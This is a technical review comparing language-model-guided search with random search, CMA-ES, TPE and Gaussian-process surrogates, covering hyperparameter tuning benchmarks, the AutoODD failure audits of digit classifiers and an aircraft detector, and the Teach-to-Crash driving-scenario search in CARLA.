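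The agent that chose the settings finished last, behind random search, although its prompt described the network, the data and the hardware. In nearly 300 trials it improved on the default settings' score of about 0.991 by less than 0.001, while TPE improved on it by about 0.014. The agent changed the settings very little between trials. With every setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average distance between one trial and the next was 0.06, compared with 1.38 for random search. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding memory crashes mattered more than searching widely. That fits most of the results in the table, but not this agent's, since it finished last despite crashing least often.

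The memory column may be the most useful part of the experiment for a tester. A crash is a failure, and a method can avoid crashes across a wide search only by learning where they occur. CMA-ES and TPE did so. Both versions of LLAMBO crashed about as often as random search, even though they had access to the record of past trials. The later version, however, excluded crashed trials from the data given to its surrogate.

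In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a configuration on every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives that proposal along with the centre, size and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, the five best configurations and the last 20 results, and it may replace the proposal with its own. CMA-ES updates on the outcome either way. The 27-billion-parameter model replaced every proposal it received. In one case it used information unavailable to CMA-ES, rounding a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and switching the network to a form of attention that needs less memory.

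It is less clear how much of Centaur's lead comes from such knowledge. Its margin over TPE is smaller than the variation between runs. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues break down, the language model made 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements, so its trials were slightly less likely to bring an improvement than those of CMA-ES. A model with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 27 billion. Occasional jumps of any kind might help CMA-ES, but none of the nine methods tests this by replacing the language model's changes with random ones. The result with Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence that knowledge helps, because Centaur reached the best average in the study, 0.9739, and fewer crashes do not explain the gain.

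Ferreira and colleagues also varied the share of trials given to the language model. With the 27-billion-parameter model, Centaur scored 0.9746 when the model proposed half of the trials and 0.9902 when it proposed 80%. The second score is far worse than that of CMA-ES alone and almost the same as that of the agent that chose every setting itself. This is likely because CMA-ES was then fitting its sampling distribution mostly to the model's proposals, which stayed close to the default, so it could no longer move the search away from there. Each share other than 30% had only two runs, on a single task, so performance could well collapse at a different share on another problem.

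### Agents that write code

Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable result a few months later. Their benchmark, AgenticBBO-Bench, has 77 tasks in five domains. They ran one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in two ways. In the direct version, the model reads the task and the results and returns the next candidate. In the agentic version, it can also run Python in a workspace any number of times before each trial. All methods start from the same initial results and have the same number of trials. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

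| Domain | Model without code | Agent with code | Best numerical optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed test functions | 0.460 | 0.661 | 0.592 (TuRBO) |
| Tuning of machine-learning models | 0.519 | 0.554 | 0.432 (Gaussian process) |
| Database tuning | 0.388 | 0.525 | 0.660 (TuRBO) |
| Chip layout | 0.465 | 0.544 | 0.527 (Gaussian process) |
| Molecule design | 0.565 | 0.840 | 0.127 (Gaussian process) |

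The agent beat the best numerical method in four of the five domains, but some of these wins are more informative than others. In chip layout, the margin is only 0.017, with two runs per task. In molecule design, the numerical methods made little progress, and the model started with a large advantage. For example, the goal of one task is to find a molecule similar to both camphor and menthol, and the task description includes both structures. The win on unnamed functions is the most surprising, because Chen and colleagues hid everything the model could have applied prior knowledge to.

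TuRBO performed best on database tuning. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation that concentrates on one region and widens or narrows it as the search succeeds or fails. The benchmark uses a model trained on measurements of a real database instead of running one. According to the task description, a setting's real meaning does not establish how much it affects that model's predictions, which may be why knowing about databases helped less. An AI system under test poses the same difficulty, because its faults depend on what it learned and may not match what people find hard.

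Extra numerical tools did not consistently improve the agent's scores. On eight of the tasks, the agent averaged 0.589 without them, 0.574 when it could get suggestions from a Gaussian process, and 0.538 with a full set of surrogate tools. The effect of the suggestions varied widely, raising the score from 0.503 to 0.680 on one database task and lowering it from 0.460 to 0.315 on another. The agent often wrote its own analysis instead. On one chip layout task, it fitted a linear model to the layouts tried so far and used the pattern to design the next one. This raised the score from 0.551 after the first new trial to 0.664 after the fourth.

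### Why the results disagree

The results for the model without code resolve part of the disagreement. That model lost to the best numerical method in three of the five domains, including the unnamed functions, which agrees with Redko and colleagues. It is still unclear why the agent did so well, and why even the model without code won at tuning machine-learning models when Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite.

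Newer models, the obvious explanation, account for little by themselves. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, ran LLAMBO and Centaur on Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than Qwen3.5-27B, and hid all names. Both methods did much worse than a standard Bayesian optimiser and sometimes worse than random sampling. The same model matched that optimiser once it could consult a surrogate. Chen and colleagues compared seven models from 2026 on one task from each domain. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 0.591, but three of the seven averaged less than a Gaussian process. Without the molecule task, only Astra averaged more than the Gaussian process. Each model ran once per task, so small gaps mean nothing, but the ranking does not support the idea that any recent model is good enough.

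Code execution explains more, since it raised the score on unnamed functions from 0.460 to 0.661 with the same language model and the same trials. This is consistent with the two update rules, because an agent that fits a model to the results has a state that changes with each result, stored in a file instead of in its weights. Ferreira and colleagues' coding agent instead used code to rewrite the training program, and had no tools for analysing past trials. Even so, with Claude Opus 4.6 it scored 0.9770, level with TPE.

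Chen's agent may also have benefited from having memorised the test functions. Brunzema and colleagues found that language models could solve the well-known Ackley function in a single step, but not after the researchers renamed its inputs and moved its optimum. Chen and colleagues also hid the identity of their functions, but the functions come from a standard benchmark. An agent with Python could perhaps recognise the type of formula from its values and fit it, which it could not do for a chatbot's failures because no such formula exists for them.

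Task descriptions affected the agent's scores in Chen's experiments. On six practical tasks, the agent averaged 0.465 with anonymous inputs and 0.595 with the real names and units. Adding expert advice lowered the average to 0.569. In a separate test on artificial functions with 12 inputs, only four of which had any effect, the agent scored 0.685 with no hints and 0.872 when told which four mattered and what shape the function had. It scored 0.682 when given a hint that listed the wrong four. Descriptions cannot explain why Chen's results conflict with those of Ferreira and colleagues, because their agents had a description too.

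The remaining differences are the length of the search and how it is scored. Ferreira and colleagues allowed around 300 trials or more and compared the best result at the end. Chen and colleagues allowed 25 new trials for tuning machine-learning models. With eight settings, CMA-ES works in batches of ten, so it can update its cloud only twice in 25 trials. Chen and colleagues' score also rewards early progress, because it gives 70% of the weight to the average of the best result so far over the whole search and 30% to the final result. Suppose one search reaches 0.6 at once and never improves, while another stays at 0 for half of the budget and then holds 0.8. The first scores 0.60 and the second 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52, although the second ends with the better answer.

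*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave each method five attempts to improve 30 published machine-learning experiments. It scored only the last attempt, with 0 for no change and 1 for matching the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407, GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, and random search scored −0.034. Scoring only the last attempt may exaggerate the agents' lead, because an agent can see which attempt did best and stay close to it, while random search is no more likely to finish on its best attempt than on any other. However, the agents also sometimes lost earlier gains.

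An early lead may not come from the language model. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, examined a method whose first trial reached 88.7% accuracy, while random search began at 83.7%. That trial used a default configuration that the researchers had written into the program, and it ran before any call to the language model. When random search started from the same default, the language model led by 0.20 percentage points after two trials. The lead was gone after five trials, and after 12 the model trailed by 0.37 points. On one dataset it stayed at the default's 73% while random search reached 82%. The main runs used a small model, Claude Haiku, and not all of the larger models got stuck on that dataset. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal starting points, because every method in their benchmark starts from the same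 results.

These comparisons all leave out the language model's own computation. Ferreira and colleagues exclude inference time, and Chen and colleagues count only trials. This omission cannot explain why the two studies disagree, but it makes the language model look better in both. A model's price is also a poor guide to how well it will search, since GPT-6 Astra cost far more per task than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which averaged 0.584.

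Search length and access to code therefore account for most of the disagreement. Another of Chen's experiments supports this reading. The agent ran about the first third of the trials, and TuRBO finished the search without calling the language model. The combination scored 0.570, compared with 0.569 for the agent alone and 0.475 for TuRBO alone. On those four tasks, nearly everything the language model contributed came early.

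### What carries over to failure search

The early advantage of language models should carry over to the search for failures, at least where the attributes have names and the system fails for reasons a person would guess. Their tendency to search narrowly should carry over too. Narrow search does no harm if it leads to the lowest point of a function, but it is a problem for a tester who wants many types of failure. CMA-ES and TuRBO are a poor remedy because they are also designed to close in on one region. The wins of CMA-ES over language models show that it uses results better, but not that it would find more types of failure.

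Other parts of the evidence apply poorly to failure search. Most of the tasks have numerical inputs, where a small change usually has a small effect, and they return a graded score. Many failure searches choose among categories and return a pass or a fail. CMA-ES is poorly suited to those searches, so the fitted alternative to the language model is more likely to be a Gaussian process over text embeddings or a simple count of failures per attribute. Optimisation benchmarks also measure the score directly, so they don't capture the search's drift towards a judge's mistakes.

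Names can also mislead a language model, and failure search is full of suggestive names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested a very simple search with three options, one of which always gave the largest reward. The option called "Highest" gave the largest reward in some runs and the smallest in others. They measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing at random would score 0.5, and UCB1, a standard rule that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried, scores 0.15.

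With helpful names, Qwen3-32B scored 0.00 because it chose the right option immediately and stayed with it. With misleading names, it scored 0.79. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 1.00 in one version, which means it chose the worst option every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly matched UCB1 whatever the names were, except on a clothing task where the names drew on general knowledge and misleading ones took it to 0.56. Each figure rests on only ten runs, and none of the three is a leading model. Warning the models that names might mislead and telling them to explore usually helped when the names were misleading but hurt when they were helpful.

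Suppose a detector misses aircraft in clear midday scenes because few of its training images showed them. A controller that predicts failures in fog and darkness may use up its tests on those conditions. If the detector fails in some foggy scenes, the controller may become even less likely to test other conditions. Random sampling doesn't depend on such predictions, so it tests midday scenes in proportion to their number.

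Cost works out differently as well. In the tuning experiments each trial took minutes on an expensive chip, so the price of choosing it hardly mattered. A chatbot query can cost less than the language model's decision to send it. If a test costs c and each choice by the language model costs m, steering finds more failures for the money only when

steered failure rate / random failure rate > 1 + m/c

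If each query to the system costs 0.1 cents and the language model's choice of that query costs another 2 cents, steered search must cause failures 21 times as often as random sampling to match its cost per failure. If each query is a simulated drive costing 50 cents, steered search only has to cause failures 1.04 times as often.

### Conditions a tester can check

The tester can measure the quality of the language model's first guesses with about 100 tests. Before running any tests, the tester asks the model for, say, 50 that the system will probably fail, and then runs them alongside 50 random ones. If 15 of the model's tests fail and two of the random ones do, the model's prior knowledge is useful. A difference of five to two could easily be chance. The tester can then repeat the exercise with codes in place of the attribute names, as Chen and colleagues did. If the model does equally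 well without the names, its success did not come from what they mean.

A good starting list from the language model does not justify letting it steer the search, because another method can start from the same list. The control used by Rodrigues and colleagues can be applied to testing by continuing one search with the language model and another with random sampling or a surrogate, both from the same 50 results. Only the difference after that point is due to steering. If there is no difference, the tester can keep the list and stop using the model to steer.

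The tester can also check directly whether the results influence the model's choices. The tester takes a history from partway through a search, shuffles the outcomes among the tests, and asks the model for the next ten tests from both the true and the shuffled version. If the two sets look alike, the model is relying on prior assumptions rather than the results. In a similar check, Huai and colleagues withheld the results of earlier attempts and performance dropped, so agents do make some use of feedback.

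A tester can check how well the model searches when its predictions are wrong by planting a fault where failures seem unlikely. For example, the tester could pick 20 daylight scenes out of the 1,440 and make the failure check report a failure for each. Random sampling without repeats takes 69 tests on average to reach the first of these. If the model regularly needs more, it is worse than chance at finding failures in regions it predicts are safe, and some of the test budget should go to tests it does not choose. Centaur did well when the model chose half or fewer of its trials, so that share is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence comes from only one task.

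The last condition is the length of the search. With a budget of 20 or 30 tests, a surrogate has little data to fit, and the language model's guesses may be the best guide. With several hundred tests, the tester should record the number of failures and failure types found after each tenth of the budget. When the language model's counts level off while those of a simpler method are still rising, the tester should switch to the simpler method.

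## Sharing control with a statistical model: the AutoODD audits

A tester who distrusts a language model's choices can make it share the search with another algorithm from the first test. In AutoODD, the system behind the aircraft audit, a language model chooses most of the tests, and a Gaussian process overrides it at random moments. The roles are reversed in Centaur, where a classical optimiser proposes every trial and the language model replaces some of them. ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions under which a system performs reliably. Martin and colleagues try to find the limits of that domain by searching for failures from outside the system.

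### One round of an audit

Before the audit starts, a person lists the categories and the keywords allowed in each. The language model receives this list, a description of the system's task and an instruction to find failures. On each turn it writes down its reasoning and then calls one function, either to run a test with one keyword from each category or to stop and summarise its findings.

Each time the language model proposes a test, the program runs the surrogate's choice instead with a fixed probability ε. Martin and colleagues tried ε = 0, which never overrides the language model, and ε = 0.1, which overrides it in about 10% of tests.

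After each test, the program updates the surrogate with the result. The surrogate has a separate Gaussian process for each category, which works on text embeddings of that category's keywords. If a cyan seven fails, the program records a failure for "seven" in one process and for "cyan" in another.

Splitting the surrogate in this way lets it learn quickly. The aircraft list has 1,440 scenes but only 22 keywords, so after 100 random tests each of the six backgrounds has come up about 17 times. But no single process models combinations of keywords. Suppose that blue threes and green fives fail and everything else passes. The digit process rates three and five as equally likely to fail, and the colour process does the same for blue and green, so blue fives and green threes look as likely to fail as the pairs that do. The paper doesn't state how the separate predictions combine into one score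 for a whole description.

The language model can learn from an override only if it is told which test ran. According to the main text, the function returns the generated input along with the result. The prompt in the appendix describes the output as only a 1 or a 0 and doesn't mention overrides. A model given only that prompt could attribute the result to the test it had requested.

### The coloured digits

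The controlled experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Martin and colleagues coloured the digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations, and trained a small neural network to name both the digit and the colour. They planted flaws by removing examples from the training data. One version was trained without sevens, another without cyan digits, and a third without ten randomly chosen pairs of digit and colour.

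The results supported their first hypothesis, that AutoODD does best when the failures follow a pattern. It found failures much faster when a whole digit or colour was missing than when ten random pairs were, and it was fastest with the missing colour. Martin and colleagues explain the last result by the embeddings, which place the names of digits closer together than the names of colours. Suppose the Gaussian process starts with a prediction of 0 everywhere and gives "six" and "seven" a correlation of 0.8. A single failed seven then raises the prediction for six to 0.8, and the override may waste tests on sixes. If "cyan" and "purple" have a correlation of only 0.3, a failed cyan digit raises the prediction for purple only to 0.3. Martin and colleagues say that normalising the Gaussian process would reduce the difference between digits and colours.

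The comparison with random pairs is hard to interpret, because removing ten pairs need not produce ten failures. A network trained without sevens never learns to answer "seven", so practically every seven fails. But a network trained without blue threes has still been trained on threes in other colours and other digits in blue, and it may well name both the digit and the colour correctly. The text doesn't report how many of the ten pairs failed. If only some did, AutoODD's result is weaker partly because there were fewer failures to find.

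The result for a pair may also depend on the image. The test generator picks a handwritten example of the digit for each query, so one blue three could pass and the next could fail. However, the prompt given to the language model states that results never change.

### Ten failures in 100 cells

The digit task is small enough that we can calculate what a search could achieve. Suppose ten of the 100 cells fail and each cell always gives the same result. Random search without repeats tests the cells in a shuffled order. The ten failures divide the 90 passes into 11 stretches: one before the first failure, nine between failures and one after the last. By symmetry, each stretch contains 90/11 ≈ 8.2 passes on average. The first failure therefore comes on test 9.2 on average, and the last on test 100 − 8.2 ≈ 92.

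If the search may repeat itself, the last few failures take far longer. When j failures remain, each test has a j/100 chance of hitting a new one, so the next takes 100/j tests on average. Finding all ten takes

100 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 293 tests.

A controller that can detect a pattern like "all sevens fail" also needs 9.2 tests on average to reach its first failure, say a blue seven. It may use one more test on another blue digit to show that the digit, not the color, causes the failure. It then tests the nine remaining sevens, for a total of about 19 tests.

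A tester who expects a whole digit or colour to fail can do better still without a language model. Ten tests (blue zero, orange one, green two and so on) cover every digit and every colour once. Exactly one must fail, and finding it takes 5.5 tests on average. The tester then tries the same digit in another colour. If that test fails, eight more cover the digit's remaining colours, and if it passes, nine more cover the original colour's remaining digits. The average total is 15 tests.

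| Search | Tests to find all ten: one digit or colour missing | Tests to find all ten: scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with repeats | 293 | 293 |
| Random, without repeats | 92 | 92 |
| Random until the first failure, then follow the pattern | 19 | 92 |
| Every digit and colour once, then follow the pattern | 15 | 92 |

The drop from 92 to 19 comes from assuming that failures share a digit or a colour. The prompt in the appendix already suggests this by giving "all 6s or all purples" as examples of a pattern. A good result on the missing digit therefore shows that the language model can follow up a kind of pattern described in its instructions, but it is weaker evidence that the model would look for one without that hint.

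The first 19 tests also don't establish that the controller has found every failing pair. If exactly one remains, and it is equally likely to be in any of the 81 untested cells, finding it takes 41 more tests on average in any order without repeats.

### Why knowledge cannot help with scattered failures

The last column of the table is the same for every search that avoids repeats, and this holds for any such search, however clever. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten failures in 100 cells. If all of them are equally likely, then after m tests and k failures, every untested cell fails with probability

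(10 − k)/(100 − m).

After 20 tests and three failures, for example, each of the other 80 cells has a 7/80 chance of failing, regardless of its digit and colour or where the three failures were. A language model's beliefs about which digits are hard to read, even mistaken ones, therefore don't affect its chance of finding a failure on the next test.

This is a case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, summarise its sharpened form, in which all searches without repeats do equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the outcomes among the cells always produces another problem in the set. The 17 trillion placements form such a set, but the 20 problems in which one whole digit or colour fails do not, since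 shuffling the outcomes of "all sevens fail" will almost always scatter the failures across several digits. They also give the average time to the first success as (N + 1)/(n + 1) for n successes among N points, which here is 101/11 ≈ 9.2.

The theorem is a poor argument against steering in practice. Igel and Toussaint point out that its condition, closure under permutation, holds for only a vanishing share of all possible problem sets. A set also fails this condition if neighbouring points can't differ as much as the most extreme results do. A detector that misses aircraft in fog at sunset will probably miss some in fog at twilight, and both a Gaussian process and a language model can use that similarity to guide the search. Even the ten removed digit pairs may not fail entirely at random, because the network might do worse on a missing pair whose digit resembles another digit.

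Scattered failures are useful for checking whether a search wastes tests. A search that never repeats a test finds t/10 failures on average after t tests. Random search with repeats finds an average of 10 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ), which is 4.0 instead of 5 after 50 tests and 6.3 instead of 10 after 100. A tester can plant scattered failures in the failure check, so that the system's behaviour has no influence, and average the results over many runs. If the controller's average falls well below t/10, it is repeating tests or stopping early.

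### The aircraft audit

In the second experiment, Martin and colleagues audited AirTrack, an existing detector with no planted flaws. It takes two consecutive greyscale frames, aligns them, detects and tracks objects, checks the detections with a second classifier, and estimates where each aircraft is. GPT-4o generated the scenes from templates based on TartanAviation, a dataset recorded around airports. The researchers then animated them using the paths of real aircraft that fixed cameras had filmed for that dataset.

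The appendix includes one exchange from the audit. The language model writes that the detector does badly in heavy rain and fog, and that it will "extract the categories with the most failed performance". It then requests an industrial area at twilight in summer, under an overcast sky with heavy rain, and the detector fails. Martin and colleagues describe the language model as the explorer and the override as the part that exploits known weaknesses. In this exchange, though, the language model also exploits known weaknesses, judging each category by its past failures roughly as the surrogate does.

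The paper compares an override that uses the surrogate to choose a scene with one that picks a scene at random, and with no override. With ε = 0.1, AutoODD found failures faster with the informed override than with the random one, and found many more than with no override. The random version is a valuable control because any interruption might help a model that keeps repeating one idea. Since the informed version did better, the surrogate's predictions seem to have helped beyond the effect of the interruption.

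On the coloured digits, the informed and random overrides had performed about equally well. Martin and colleagues conclude from this difference that the surrogate becomes more useful as the list of possible tests grows, which was their third hypothesis. This is plausible, since keeping track of 1,440 scenes is harder for a language model than keeping track of 100 cells. But the two experiments also differ in the system under test, the number of categories and the origin of the failures. A more direct test would keep AirTrack and shorten the list, for instance to 120 scenes by fixing the time of day and the cloud cover.

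The curves show how many failures each version found, but not what share of AirTrack's true failures that was, because there is no list of them. Testing all 1,440 scenes once would have produced one, at least for one image per scene. The text also gives no failure counts, so readers can't tell from it how large the gaps between the versions are.

The failures occurred on pictures generated by GPT-4o. The paper doesn't report that anyone checked whether each picture matched its description or whether the aircraft was visible, and generated images can cause false failures. Nearly a fifth of the 1,440 scenes on the list also describe weather that a pilot would rarely or never meet. In 216 of them, there is heavy rain, snow or a thunderstorm under a clear sky, and in another 54, it snows in summer under some cloud. Failures on these scenes are weak evidence about safety in the air.

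### Consulting the surrogate

In one version, the language model had no override but could call a function, get_uncertainty, to get the surrogate's uncertainty about a description. The language model called this function much more often than the override would have stepped in. Even so, this version found failures significantly more slowly than the versions with the informed or random override, in line with the fourth hypothesis.

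One of the two causes Martin and colleagues suggest is variation in which descriptions the model chose to query. The function takes one description per call, so the model has to propose a scene before it can find out how uncertain the surrogate is about it. The override ranks all 1,440 scenes and picks the most uncertain. If the model queried 20 of them, chosen without regard to uncertainty, and tested the most uncertain of those, that scene would on average rank about 69th on the full list (1,441/21).

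The other suggested cause is that the model could choose a test it had already run, although the prompt forbids this three times and explains that the result will not change. Repeats lengthen a small search considerably, as the figures of 92 and 293 show. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, prove that for any set of problems, a random order without repeats can be expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen search that repeats itself, so they recommend the random order as a benchmark. This does not hold for every individual search. A controller that spots "all sevens fail" could waste more than 70 tests and still finish before the random order. But on problems where the language model finds no such pattern, any repeats make it slower than this simplest baseline.

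Software can prevent repeats better than a prompt can. Igel and Toussaint note that any search can avoid repeats by using a database of the points already tried. In AutoODD, the program could check each requested description against past requests and return the earlier result instead of running a repeat. Martin and colleagues don't report doing this, so it is unclear how much of the gap would have remained.

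A ban on repeats makes sense only if the same description always gives the same result. GPT-4o's images of a scene vary, and if AirTrack misses the aircraft in 30% of them, a single test will miss the weakness 70% of the time. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) handles this by counting a scenario as a failure if its expected severity over repeated runs reaches a threshold. Because those runs are resource-intensive, the method uses a less demanding stand-in system to help decide which scenarios to run. For the aircraft audit, a tester could retest each failed scene on a few new images and count those tests separately from the search for new failures.

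The comparison also changes two things at once: whether the statistical model overrides the language model or only advises it, and what information it supplies. According to the published algorithm, the override acts on predicted failure, whereas get_uncertainty returns uncertainty. The advice may have been less useful, or the language model may have used good advice badly. The second explanation is plausible because, when Anthropic tested another auditing agent with 13 sets of tools, tools that supplied accurate evidence often failed to improve its performance. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did benefit from consulting a surrogate in experiments by Brunzema and colleagues. The text of the AutoODD paper does not name its language model, and one from 2025 or earlier may have been worse at using tools.

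A fairer version of the experiment would give the language model a function that returns the ten untested scenes the surrogate rates highest. The model would then have the same information as the override, and only the final choice would differ.

### What the override selects

The paper describes the override in three ways. In the algorithm, it picks the description w with the highest f(w)p(w), where f is the predicted failure and p is the share of real use (the operating distribution). In the surrounding text, it picks the region with the highest predicted failure, and in the discussion of results, it picks the input with the most uncertainty. An example with invented numbers shows how much these rules can differ.

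| Untested scene | Predicted failure f | Share of real use p | Uncertainty | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twilight fog over tall mountains | 0.80 | 1% | 0.10 | Highest f |
| Overcast afternoon over open fields | 0.30 | 5% | 0.15 | Highest f × p |
| Snow at sunset over high rises | 0.20 | 0.5% | 0.40 | Highest uncertainty |

The first rule directs the search toward more of a known failure, the second toward failures that matter in use, and the third toward information. The paper's explanations of its results do not make clear which rule the program used. According to one passage, a higher ε helps AutoODD exploit patterns but reduces exploration. According to another, the override helps in the aircraft audit because it puts more weight on exploration. The paper gives no operating distribution for either experiment. If every description was equally likely, p drops out and the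 first two rules are the same.

Multiplying by p also mixes two aims that *ProEval* (2026), another method based on Gaussian processes, keeps apart. Its first aim is to estimate average performance in use,

S = ∫ f(x)p(x) dx,

where f is a score such as the severity of errors. Its second is to find the set of failing inputs, {x : f(x) ≥ λ}, for a chosen threshold λ. The operating distribution appears only in the first expression. A tester who wants to map every weakness may therefore want to leave p out of the search, and use it afterwards to decide which failures to repair first.

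### The claim of full coverage

Martin and colleagues' second hypothesis was that AutoODD is guaranteed to cover the whole list whenever ε is above zero. The published algorithm does not guarantee this, because it does not exclude descriptions that have already been tested. After a cyan seven fails, its predicted failure stays high, so the override can keep selecting it and never select descriptions with low predictions.

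A Gaussian process becomes more certain wherever tests accumulate, so choosing the most uncertain description would spread the tests more widely across keywords. It wouldn't necessarily spread them across combinations, because AutoODD's processes track only individual keywords. For example, ten tests can include every digit and colour once and leave 90 combinations untried. The override could then repeat the same ten pairs forever while still testing every keyword equally often.

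The symbols f and p come from *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023), whose method has features that AutoODD lacks. They tested a runway detector over two numerical settings, the glide slope and the distance to the runway, using a single Gaussian process as the surrogate for both. Each round runs three tests, each chosen by a different rule. One explores where the surrogate is uncertain, one refines the boundary between passes and failures, and one samples from the region where the surrogate predicts failures.

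Only the exploring rule aims at covering the space. It picks the point with the highest value of

σ(x)p(x)^(1/αt),

where σ is the surrogate's uncertainty, t the number of the round and α a constant. As t grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the operating distribution loses its influence. With α = 1, a condition that is 100 times rarer than another starts with a 100-fold disadvantage, but by round 100 the disadvantage has shrunk to about 5%. Rare conditions therefore get their turn, and Moss and colleagues can say that the search explores the whole space in the limit. AutoODD's product f(w)p(w) is closest to their third rule, which they never rely on for coverage.

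Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their override can miss failures unconnected to the ones already found, and they suggest picking a random input instead. A random override would eventually reach every scene, but at ε = 0.1 it would take an average of 14,400 tests to reach any particular one of the 1,440 scenes. The language model can also end the audit at any time, so there is no guarantee that every scene will be reached. With ε = 0, the audits finished much sooner, and in the aircraft case they found far fewer failures. This suggests that the model tends to stop once it judges its explanation adequate.

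A tester can cover a finite list without an override by refusing repeats and stopping only when every item has been tested, but this is exhaustive testing. With a smaller budget, the tester can run a pairwise test set before the language model makes its first choice.

### Whether the language model earns its share

The experiments show that a surrogate can improve a search led by a language model, but they do not show whether adding a language model improves a search led by a surrogate. Running the same code with ε = 1, so that the surrogate chooses every test, would have addressed this, but the text reports only ε = 0 and ε = 0.1. That search would resemble the Bayesian red teaming of Lee and colleagues. Martin and colleagues cite that method and call its design transferable to physical testing, but they do not run it as a baseline.

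The AutoODD audits also lack two simpler baselines. The first is a table of failure rates per keyword, with a controller that combines the keywords with the highest rates and skips any scene it has already tested. Each category has at most ten keywords, so the table could do much of what the Gaussian processes do. The second is a small set of tests that includes every keyword once, which finds a missing digit or colour in about 15 tests. If AutoODD does no better than these baselines, its language model adds little beyond the written summary, which the tester could also get by giving the finished results to a language model.

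Another limitation is that ε is fixed, and AutoODD has no mechanism for detecting whether the language model's tests or the surrogate's fail more often. Suppose that 2% of the language model's tests fail and 20% of the surrogate's do. With ε = 0.1, 100 tests yield about four failures, although the surrogate alone might have found 20. If the rates are reversed, the same ε yields about 18 failures.

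Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025), in *LLINBO*, propose three ways of deciding during the search when to act on a language model's suggestion and when to return to Bayesian optimisation. Each has a guarantee about regret, which is how far a trial falls short of the best possible one. For common kernels, total regret grows more slowly than the number of trials, so average regret approaches zero however bad the language model's suggestions are. No such guarantee is possible if the language model always makes 90% of the choices, because its bad choices would keep the average up. Chang and colleagues tested the approach in simulations and on a 3D-printing task. But the guarantee covers only the search for a single best point, so a method that satisfies it could still find one severe failure and miss every other type.

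## Using a language model to redirect searches in simulation

AutoODD overrides its language model at random moments, whether or not the search is going well. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) instead changes course when the results stop improving. It uses a cheap language model, the Student, to write driving scenarios and calls in a stronger one, the Teacher, when progress stalls.

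### The grid and the stagnation rule

The system under test is the built-in autopilot of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The tested car occupies the center of a nine-cell grid, and two other vehicles move among the other eight cells, which include front-left, ahead and right. Each of these two vehicles follows six instructions, one for every ten seconds of a one-minute drive, and each instruction gives a cell and a speed of up to 60 mph. For example, a vehicle might start front-left at 32 mph and then cut in ahead of the car.

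The grid comes from *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024), which reports that other methods spend much of their search bringing vehicles close to the tested car. If speeds are grouped into bands of 10 mph, each instruction has 8 × 7 = 56 possible values, so 12 instructions allow about 10²¹ scenarios. That is too many to test, but software can easily check whether a scenario has the right format.

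The Student, gpt-5-nano, writes ten scenarios at a time, for 45 batches per run. Its prompt shows the last ten results and asks for frequent, early and varied collisions that the car could have avoided. After each batch, the program calculates the collision rate (CR) and the average time to collision (TTC) over the last ten scenarios. It compares them with reference values from the last time the search was making progress:

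collisions are on track if CR ≥ 90% or CR − CR_ref ≥ 2 percentage points

timing is on track if TTC ≤ 12 s or TTC_ref − TTC ≥ 1 s

If both are on track, the reference values are updated and the Student continues alone. Otherwise the Teacher, gpt-5-mini, writes one line of guidance for the next batch, such as telling one vehicle to cut in while the other blocks the escape route.

Ghazal and colleagues intended the Teacher to step in infrequently, but it guided 78% of scenarios in one experimental setup and 90% in the other, or about 35 and 40 of the 45 batches. The timing target probably explains this, because collisions came after 17 to 19 seconds on average. Chance also plays a part, since a search with a steady collision rate of 91% would still produce fewer than nine collisions in ten scenarios about 23% of the time.

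The rule also does not measure variety. If the Student found one crash that happened within 12 seconds and repeated it forever, it would meet both targets and the program would never call the Teacher.

### Teach-to-Crash against PAFOT and ChatScene

Ghazal and colleagues compared their method with two others. One, PAFOT, runs a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, on the same grid. It favours scenarios in which the vehicles are close together and have a short estimated time to collision. When the scores stop improving, it restarts at a random point. This also redirects a stalled search, but without a language model.

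In the other method, *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024), a language model describes a dangerous situation and splits the description into the other vehicle's behaviour, the road and the starting positions. The program then retrieves a matching piece of Scenic code for each part and assembles the pieces into a scene. Ghazal and colleagues use *ChatScene* as their example of a language model that writes tests without seeing the results.

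Each method ran ten times in each setup, on a single map with two other vehicles in sunny weather. The tested car's target speed was 60 mph in the faster setup and 48 mph in the slower one. The first three rows of the table show averages across the two setups.

| Measure | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios ending in a collision | 90.79% | 79.09% | 64.03% |
| Average time to collision | 18.31 s | 23.71 s | 30.32 s |
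| Collisions per simulated hour | 136.21 | 179.44 | under 46 |
| Share of collisions labelled avoidable, faster setup | 39.80% | 30.91% | 23.56% |
| Share of collisions labelled avoidable, slower setup | 80.27% | 30.80% | 78.65% |

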